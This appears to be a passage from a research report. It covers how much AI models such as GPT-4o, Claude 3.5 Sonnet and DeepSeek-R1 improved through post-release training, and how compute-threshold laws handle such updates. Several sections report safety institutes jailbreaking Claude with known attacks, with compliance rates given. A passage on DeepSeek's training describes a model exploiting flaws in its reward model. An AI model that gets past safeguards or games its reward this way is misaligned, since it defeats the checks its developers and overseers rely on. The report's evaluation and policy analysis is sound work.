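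If the inference is right, six months of updates produced little or no lasting gain on these tests. GPT-4o's GPQA score rose by 3.2 points in August, then fell by 7.1 in November. On Epoch's index, GPT-4o gained less than one point over the whole period, well within the margin of error. The updates may have improved things that these tests don't measure, such as writing style. OpenAI went on changing GPT-4o inside ChatGPT in 2025.

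It is less certain that the Turbo snapshots share a base. The name and context window size stayed the same, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4 Turbo* still lists the launch price. The January snapshot looks like a minor update of the November base. By April, however, OpenAI may have changed more than the post-training. It had announced in November that the stable release of Turbo would also accept images, which until then required a separate preview model.

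Sources also disagree about the April snapshot's knowledge cutoff. Artificial Analysis gives April 2023 for Turbo, while DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4 Turbo*, a less reliable source, gives 30 December 2023 for the April version. If the later date is correct, OpenAI probably trained the model on eight more months of text, which could explain some of the gain. The April snapshot is a plausible example of a large improvement on an existing base, but post-training may not have been the only cause.

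The June 2023 update of GPT-4, which probably kept the original base, shows no sign of general improvement. The June snapshot scored about four points lower than the March snapshot on the index in the edition above and two points lower in the other. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* also lists a fall from 36% to 31% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch has said elsewhere that it could not obtain a result for the March snapshot on that test, so the two figures may come from different testers and are weak evidence of a loss.

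The base model therefore probably changed in May 2024, between the original GPT-4 and the GPT-4o of late 2024, and may also have changed in November 2023. Comparing the two models measures the combined effect of everything OpenAI changed, including new pre-training, and can't show how much post-training improved the 2023 base.

Testers have little time left to improve these measurements. OpenAI shut off the November and January Turbo snapshots on 26 March 2026, according to a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI plans to retire the August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

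## 2023 to 2024: the first rules based on training compute

Governments wrote their first rules based on training compute while OpenAI was updating GPT-4. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI a week before the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. The EU adopted its AI Act a month after the launch of GPT-4o, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 later that summer. All three used a compute threshold to select the models that needed oversight, but only SB 1047 set a separate threshold for later training.

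### The US executive order

Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". The definition in the Federal Register (2023) covers large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. The definition therefore took some account of what further training might bring out. In practice, the duty to report depended on compute. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

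The order did not specify whether training after release counted. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, released it, and later used another 3 × 10^25 to update it. Adding the two would put the updated model over the threshold, while treating the update as a separate training run would leave both below it.

Companies had to keep reporting on a model above the threshold after its release. They had to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to report every quarter on their activities, their plans for the next six months, and any changes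 to their earlier answers. The government would probably have heard about a major update within months, although the order did not require the company to test it.

The system was barely tested. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), no developer had officially reported a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025 (Institute for Law & AI, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*).

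### The EU AI Act and training "prior to deployment"

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. By July 2024, developers had officially reported only one model on the EU market above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, but outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above the threshold.

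The Act explains which training counts toward the threshold in recital 111, not in the article that sets the threshold. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts and regulators interpret the Act but do not create duties themselves. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, the total includes compute used for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Post-training therefore counts if it happens before deployment, but for a company that keeps training a released model, "deployment" could mean either the first release or the release of each new version.

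The difference could decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 5 × 10^23 on post-training, releases the model, and six months later releases an update that took another 8 × 10^23. If the count stops at the first release, the total stays at 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold, however much the developer trains the model afterwards. If each version has its own deployment, the update's total is 1.03 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The developer might also argue that the update is a separate model that took only 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

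The word "cumulative" and the purpose of the threshold both support counting all the compute that went into the updated version. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing its training later. But the recital's wording meant developers could reasonably argue that the count stopped at the first release. The question stayed open until July 2025, when the Commission decided to treat a developer's later versions of a model as the same model.

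The ambiguity mattered less for models already well above the threshold. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have exceeded the threshold before any update. For a model like that, it was unclear whether the developer had to evaluate it again each time it changed.

### SB 1047 and its separate test for fine-tuning

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applies to a "covered model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, creates a new covered model and becomes its developer.

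Legislators changed this second test as the bill progressed. An earlier version set it at a quarter of the original training compute, so the original developer had to give others enough information to work out the figure, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A later analysis for the California State Assembly includes the fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations but not yet the $10 million condition. A fixed figure is easier to apply to someone else's model, but it becomes relatively stricter as models grow, because it equals 30% of the training compute for a model at 10^26 operations and only 3% for one at 10^27.

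Ordinary updates would have used far less compute than that. The bill treated them as "covered model derivatives", a category that included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned copies. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. In its safety protocol, the developer had to describe how it would test for the risks of post-training modifications, which included new tools as well as further training. It also had to re-evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards every year. SB 1047 was therefore the clearest of the three rules about what should happen after release, although a yearly review could come many months after an important update.

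Read literally, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for less was neither a new covered model nor, on that ground, a derivative. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, $10 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, well above what most fine-tuning used at the time. This gap was probably a drafting error. It might have made little difference, since developers almost always combine a model with other software before they offer it to customers, and such a combination was a derivative anyway.

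Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and California passed a different law, SB 53, the following year.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers had already pointed out that a developer could improve a finished model a great deal with very little training compute, which was a problem for all such thresholds. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. For each improvement technique, they estimated how much extra pre-training would have given the same benefit, and called this the compute-equivalent gain.

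Suppose a model with training compute *C* scores *p* on a test, and the technique raises its score to *p\**. Let *C′* be the compute needed to train a model that scores *p\** without the technique. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as using five times the compute in pre-training.

One of their examples is an experiment that fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3 on 7,500 mathematical word problems. The experimenters also trained a second copy of each model, called a verifier, to judge whether a proposed solution was correct. The fine-tuned model then generated 100 solutions to each test problem, and its answer was the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model did better than the 175-billion-parameter model did without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model had taken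 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

Training the verifier took very little compute. It used about 150 million tokens (7,500 problems × 100 solutions × about 200 tokens), or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pre-training. Most of the added compute came after training, because writing and checking 100 solutions took about 200 times as much compute as writing one.

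Several of the other techniques are early forms of what developers now do when they update a model:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | None for translation, more than 20 for facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
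| Training it on its own solutions to coding puzzles, after checking them automatically | More than 22 on coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Training it on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, more than 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training it to follow instructions, using human examples and preferences | None on many tests, more than 130 on some | 0.31% | Unchanged |

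Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from the papers that introduced the techniques, whose researchers had reason to choose flattering tests. A large gain can also mean that extra pre-training barely helps on a particular test. For example, the highest figure for instruction training, above 3,900, is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which the training had aimed to improve. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the step-by-step estimate with data from newer models, the gains were smaller. A gain of 5 on mathematics does not make a model equivalent to one with five times the training compute, because pre-training improves many skills at once.

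But even a modest gain could let a much more capable model stay below a threshold. An update might add 1% to the compute of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and have a gain of 5 on programming. The total would rise to 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold, but the model would program as well as one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting later training more carefully would not help much, since the update used so little compute. Davidson and colleagues concluded that governments also needed ways to oversee post-training and deployment, partly because many more people could afford to improve a model than to pre-train one. They also advised developers to test models with the best available techniques, and to act before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, in case new techniques raised it further.

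Some techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, involve no training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) takes up this problem and points out that a threshold that counted the compute used to answer questions would depend on both the model and how people use it. After the AI Act's rules for these models had taken effect, CERRE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, repeated the broader objection that training compute could quickly become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning and similar methods improve.

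### A first filter or a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute would, but they still defended using compute thresholds only to decide which models get a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards are necessary. They argued that compute suits the first step because it is known before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and small companies rarely use enough to be affected. They called it a very crude proxy for risk because it is only loosely tied to capability, and capability is only one cause of risk.

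They also disagreed with recital 111, arguing that post-training compute shouldn't count even when it was used before deployment. Scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there was no similar evidence for a combined total of pre-training and post-training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute. In the cases they knew of, it never added more than about 14%, except for one small robotics model. Recounting compute after every round of fine-tuning would be a heavy burden for little benefit.

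Under this proposal, an update could never push a model over the threshold. Regulators would allow for later improvements when setting the threshold, by considering what finished products could do and perhaps making it ten times lower as a precaution. For models above the threshold, Heim and Koessler suggested new evaluations periodically and whenever an enhanced version constitutes a new model family. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an enhanced version of a closed model constitutes a new family.

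How well a compute threshold works as a filter depends on how much later training can improve a model. Heim and Koessler expected that it would not let models skip several generations of pre-training. They estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a gain equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute corresponds to between one and just over two years of growth. If that range is right, the filter would work well for models far below the threshold, but could miss updated models within a factor of 20 of it. Their case for ignoring post-training compute also relied on how developers trained models at the time, and would weaken if developers began to use much more compute at that stage.

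In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted that compute was reliable enough even as a filter. She pointed out that the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Small models had improved quickly, but this is weaker evidence about compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on many more tokens, using more compute.

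Hooker's practical objections apply more directly to updates. Developers often publish a model between stages of training and others continue training it, so the total compute may be difficult to add up. The laws also gave little guidance on how to count compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise describes a need for standard methods. The amount of compute also does not show whether training made a model more dangerous or safer.

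Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with a ranking that regulators would revise every year. They would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests of performance and risk. An update that greatly improved a model could then bring the model under scrutiny even if the update used almost no compute. But because the ranking would be relative, a model could become more dangerous without moving up if its competitors improved as quickly. The ranking would also rely on test scores, which Heim and Koessler considered too easy to manipulate and available too late for a first filter.

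A fixed threshold also has to be revised, which the AI Act allows the Commission to do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable for regulators, but it would also exempt more models that their developers could later improve at little cost.

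## October 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and a better version, with the same name, price and speed, on 22 October. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the new version scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the old one. That was a large gain for four months' work, given that OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o that year brought little or no lasting gain on OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic has not said whether the two versions share a base model.

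### What improved and what did not

Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* compares the two versions on more than a dozen tests, including these:

| Test | Task | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | Fixing bugs and adding features | 64% | 78% |
| TAU-bench, airline | Customer service under company rules | 36.0% | 46.0% |
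| TAU-bench, retail | The same, for a shop | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| DocVQA | Reading scanned documents | 95.2% | 94.2% |

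The largest gains came on tasks that take many steps and use tools. In TAU-bench, for example, the model deals with a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's policies. The tests where scores barely changed mostly ask for a single answer, and both versions scored above 90% on them, leaving little room to improve.

People who chatted with both versions noticed less of a difference in coding. They preferred the October version's coding answers 52% of the time, hardly more than chance, and its work on documents 61% of the time. A chat may not show how well a model can search through a large program and correct its own mistakes.

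The upgrade also changed how often the model refused requests. In a set of real conversations, the October version refused 5.3% of harmless requests, down from 11.0%, and 89.2% of toxic ones, down from 96.4%. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, wrong refusals rose from 1.7% to 4.3%.

The main new ability was operating a computer. The model receives a screenshot and produces mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, which other software carries out. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks within 15 steps each. The next-best system scored 7.8%, and people score about 72%. With a better prompt and up to 50 steps, the model reached 22%. Anthropic gave no OSWorld score for the June version, so it is unclear how much of this ability was new.

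### How much of the coding gain came from the model

A SWE-bench score measures an agent, which is a model together with its scaffold, and Anthropic kept its scaffold simple. A prompt suggests an approach to the problem, and the model has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model chooses each step and continues until it decides it has finished or fills its 200,000-token context window. Anthropic put much of its effort into making the tools hard to misuse. For instance, models sometimes lost track of which folder they were in, so the editing tool accepts only full file paths.

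Anthropic reports that it used this scaffold for all the models it compared, so the two versions seem to have run under the same conditions. But Anthropic had optimised the scaffold for the October version, and the June version might have scored more than 33.4% with tools and prompts designed for it.

The internal coding test is some reassurance because Anthropic had designed it by June, before the upgrade. The first version scored 64% then, and the October version scored 78% on what Anthropic describes as the same test. That 14-point gain is close to the one on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench gain is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the October version solved 78 more of the 500 problems, a difference of about five times its standard error.

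*SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by Princeton University, gives the October version 38.0%. Princeton used a different agent and ran it once, at a cost of $67. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists a score of 53% in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. Reported scores for the same weights therefore differ by 15 points, about as much as the scores of the June and October versions.

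The leaderboard has no score for the June version, so Princeton's figure does not show that Anthropic exaggerated the improvement. Measured from Anthropic's 33.4% for that version, the gain would be less than five points using the 38.0% score and almost 20 using the 53% score, but both comparisons change the agent as well as the model. A fair independent check would have run both versions with Princeton's agent.

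Anthropic had probably found better ways to train models to repair software and applied them to both the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model announced the same day. Haiku scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than the June Sonnet, even though it was much weaker at science, scoring 41.6% on GPQA Diamond against the June Sonnet's 59.4%. Some of the upgraded Sonnet's gain on SWE-bench Verified could also have come from memorized answers, which OpenAI later found in every leading model it tested on that benchmark.

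### What other testers measured

Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* shows a modest overall improvement on Epoch's index, from 130 for the June version to 133 for the October version. GPT-5, released ten months later, scores 150, so the upgrade covered 15% of the gap between the June version and GPT-5. By comparison, Epoch's pages show a gain of about seven points over the twenty months from the first GPT-4 to the last GPT-4o snapshot of 2024.

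Results vary widely across the individual tests on Epoch's page. The score on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions with misleading details, rose from 28% to 41%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that the model solves by writing code, it rose from 31% to 40%, and on the hardest MATH problems it rose from 52% to 57%. These results make it unlikely that the upgrade helped only with SWE-bench or with Anthropic's own scaffold.

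On GPQA Diamond, however, Epoch lists a rise of one point, from 54% to 55%, whereas Anthropic reported a rise of almost six points. The test has 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. Both results are compatible with a small gain but too imprecise to establish one.

The same page lists METR's time horizons, which nearly doubled, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 20 minutes 31 seconds. METR's estimates are very imprecise, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. Other tests of multi-step work also improved, which supports the direction.

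### Whether the versions share a base

Anthropic disclosed little about how it made the October version. It said the increase in risk-related capabilities was consistent with better training and better methods of drawing out what the model could do. It also mentioned training the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. It did not describe the base model.

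The strongest evidence that the two versions share a base model is that both have a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Anthropic had newer text available, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, also released that autumn, has a cutoff of July 2024. A new pre-training run for Sonnet would probably have included some of that text. The unchanged price and speed also suggest that the network is the same size.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complicated this account in an interview that November. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Fridman asked what explained the big leap in the new Sonnet's performance, and Amodei replied that it had been "across the board", in pre-training, post-training and evaluations. This could mean that Anthropic had done new pre-training for the October version. But Amodei then described a rise in coding scores from 3% to about 50%, which covers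 several generations of models, so he may have been talking about the longer trend.

Later in the interview, Amodei said that improvements in pre-training can let a developer quickly make a better pre-trained model with "the same size and shape" as an earlier one. Such a model could have the same price and speed as the old one, so matching price and speed are weak evidence that the two Sonnets share a base model.

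Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, for "a few $10M's". That puts the training in roughly the first four months of 2024, before the June release. The essay does not distinguish the June and October versions, so the dates may apply only to the first. If they apply to both, Anthropic probably made the October version from the same base, since its main training run would also have ended by about April 2024.

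Amodei also denied that a larger or more expensive model was involved in training Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* explains that he was responding to a rumour that Anthropic had used text generated by an unreleased model, Opus 3.5. His denial rules out that explanation of the model's quality, but the upgraded Sonnet could still have been built on a new base model.

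A shared base model is the more likely explanation, mainly because of the knowledge cutoff, but no primary source confirms it. Anthropic may also have done some mid-training on the old base before the new post-training. The upgrade is therefore good evidence that a model can improve a lot under the same name, but weaker evidence that post-training alone caused the improvement.

### One name for two models

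Anthropic called the October release "the upgraded" or "the new" Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A week later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024) announced that the model was coming to GitHub's coding assistant, without either label in its title. Many users called the October version "Claude 3.6" instead. When Fridman asked why Anthropic had not used that number, Amodei said that models differ in too many ways for ordinary software numbering to work, but agreed that the company "should have had a better name".

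Developers could tell the versions apart by their dated identifiers, claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Users of Anthropic's chat product had less information about which version they were using. In the last day or two before the release, Anthropic tested the new version with a small share of users, some of whom remarked that Claude had become much better. Amodei said that, apart from such tests, a Claude model's weights change only when Anthropic introduces a new model.

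The shared name also made later claims harder to check. In the January essay, Amodei argued that Sonnet, though many months older than a new model from DeepSeek, was still better at coding. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, objected that the Sonnet with the coding lead was the newer version. If so, Amodei was citing the newer version's performance but the original's age.

Anthropic documented both versions in addenda to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) rather than in separate cards. It named the next Sonnet Claude 3.7, skipping 3.6, which users had already adopted for the October version. Later Sonnet releases also received their own numbers, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* is a separate document of well over a hundred pages. Customers can infer from a new number that the model has changed, but not whether it has a new base.

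### The joint test by the US and UK institutes

The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom tested the October version before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They compared it with the June version, OpenAI's o1-preview and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, though not every test included all four models. This was the first time the two institutes had published results of such tests together, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

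The exercise is unusually useful for measuring the upgrade, because the testers ran both versions of Sonnet with the same agents and had tuned those agents for both:

| Test | June | October | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench hacking challenges, one attempt | 25.3% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 46% | 57% | 23% |
| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert, ten attempts | 82% | 90% | 52% |
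| UK: hacking tasks for an apprentice, ten attempts | 29% | 36% | 0% |
| UK: software engineering | 64% | 66% | 48% |
| UK: general reasoning with tools | 29% | 47% | 35% |

The October version did better on every line, but most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. On the machine-learning tasks, where 0% means no improvement to the program and 100% matches the best human result, the 11-point gain is only slightly larger than its standard error of about nine points. The gain on the UK's apprentice-level tasks is a single task, from four out of 14 to five. The clearest gain was in general reasoning, and the institutes' summary understates it by comparing the October version with GPT-4o, the best of the other models, rather than the June version.

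The software result contrasts with the 15.6-point gain on SWE-bench. The software result combines six kinds of task, and the upgraded model did better on some and worse on others. The success rate at debugging small libraries rose from 60% to 95%, while the rate at building an imitation of Anthropic's API fell from 50% to 20%. Each model made only 20 attempts at each of these tasks, so the size of both changes is uncertain. UK AISI also reported problems with its data, including technical failures that it may have counted as model failures.

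Cybench could hardly have detected a moderate improvement. Given ten attempts at each of its 40 challenges, the October version solved 32.5%, not much more than its 26.5% with one attempt. If every challenge had been equally hard for it, ten independent attempts would have raised the figure to about 95%, since

1 − (1 − 0.265)^10 ≈ 0.95.

The model never solved most of the challenges, but it solved some almost every time. All four models failed every attempt at the same 25 of the 40 challenges. The June version solved one more challenge than the October version over ten attempts, but it succeeded at that challenge only once, so the difference means little.

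US AISI tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The October version did worse than human experts at planning how to clone DNA, correcting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts at analysing DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

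Both institutes got past the model's safeguards with known techniques. UK AISI had developed one attack against the June version, which complied with 98.7% of harmful requests on the first attempt. Under the same attack, the October version complied with 77.8% on the first attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five attempts. An attack usually works best on the model it was designed for, so the lower first-attempt rate does not show that the safeguards had improved. A second attack worked better on the October version than on the June one, and a third worked worse.

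The institutes warned that their results did not show whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them on 19 November, four weeks after it.

### What Anthropic had to do before releasing it

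No AI law in force when the upgraded model was released seems to have required Anthropic to test it or to notify anyone. The EU's AI Act had entered into force in August, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 the month before. The US executive order of 2023 required reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

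Sonnet was probably below that threshold. At Heim and Koessler's low estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, a training cost of $30 million to $50 million would buy 4 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 operations. This is a rough calculation from Amodei's "few $10M's", and Anthropic has not published the real figure. If it is about right, an ordinary update would not have brought the total to 10^26. The order might still have required Anthropic to report on a larger model in training, but not because of the Sonnet upgrade.

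The institutes' tests were voluntary, as were the commitments behind Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June, refers to commitments the company had made to the White House, to the G7 and at a summit in Seoul to do targeted testing before any major release. UK AISI had also tested the June version and shared its results with US AISI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect a week before the upgrade, also required the company to do a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. A model met this standard if its results on risk-related tests had improved as much as they would from at least four times the training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The first condition relied on a measure that Anthropic planned to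 track during pre-training, so the second was more likely to apply to a post-training update.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the previous policy had set that interval at three months. Anthropic explained that three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The two Sonnets came out four months apart, which is longer than the old limit but shorter than the new one.

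In October, Anthropic stated that the upgraded Sonnet had not triggered the full assessment, but it did not show how it had counted the six months. In June, it had named Claude 3 Opus as the model that had gone through the full process. Anthropic released Opus in March 2024 and published its assessment of the model in May. If no other model had gone through the process since, more than seven months had passed since the release of Opus, but probably less than six since the assessment was published. Whether six months had passed therefore depended on the starting date, which the policy did not specify.

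Anthropic still ran safety tests on the upgraded model. It found stronger capabilities in all three areas it examined: weapons such as biological and chemical ones, cyberattacks, and autonomous software work. It concluded that none required the stricter safeguards of its next safety level, ASL-3, and released the model under ASL-2, the same level as the June version. The addendum gives no scores for these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much closer the upgrade brought the model to the ASL-3 threshold.

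## 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning on existing bases

In September 2024, a month before Anthropic upgraded Sonnet, OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1-preview or which base model it used. DeepSeek published its models' weights and described much of their training, so its releases between December 2024 and December 2025 are the best record of how much capability a developer can add to an existing base model, and at what cost.

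### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's method. At each training step, the model receives 32 questions and answers each one 16 times. The answers differ because the model picks every token partly at random. A program then scores each answer for correctness and for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer.

The next step is to compare each answer with the others in its group of 16:

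advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect on training.

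Finally, training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each adjustment small, the training objective gives no benefit for changing an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and it adds a penalty as the network diverges from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the network could still change substantially over the full run of 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers.

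If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one right answer in about 28% of groups (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28), while one that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in about 1.6%. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems, as one pre-trained on a lot of mathematics and code will.

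Developers could make large gains without a new base because reinforcement learning requires only final answers or tests. Nobody has to write worked solutions, so a developer can train on far more problems than people could solve by hand. The model also learns to make use of longer answers. During DeepSeek's run, the typical response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200.

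The method works less well where a program can't check the answer. DeepSeek used a second model to score answers for general helpfulness. When DeepSeek trained on those scores for too long, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek limited this kind of training to the last 400 steps of R1's final stage.

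### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts that sends each token through only a few of them. In V3's case the network picks eight experts out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count in the standard formula for training compute. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

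6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of the EU's threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 and cites DeepSeek's reported figures of 2.8 million GPU hours and $5.6 million. The later releases added much less:

| Release | What DeepSeek trained | Added training | Example of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | V3 base, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 147,000 GPU hours, 5% of V3's | AIME 2024: 39.6% (V3) to 79.8% |
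| V3-0324, March 2025 | Probably the V3 base, with new post-training | Undisclosed | AIME 2024: 39.6% (V3) to 59.4% |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | Reportedly the V3 base, with more post-training | Undisclosed | AIME 2025: 70% (R1) to 87.5% |
| V3.1, August 2025 | V3 base, with 839 billion more tokens and new post-training | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 6% of V3's, plus post-training | SWE-bench Verified: 45.4% (V3-0324) to 66.0% |
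| V3.2, December 2025 | V3.1 base, with 946 billion more tokens and new post-training | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, 6% of V3's, plus post-training costing over 10% of pre-training | SWE-bench Verified: 66.0% (V3.1) to 73.1% |

DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base, without any fine-tuning. This raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The upgraded Sonnet had scored 16.0% on the same test. Comparing R1-Zero with the untrained base exaggerates the gain, because V3, the assistant DeepSeek had made from the same base by ordinary post-training, scored 39.6%, just over half of R1-Zero's score.

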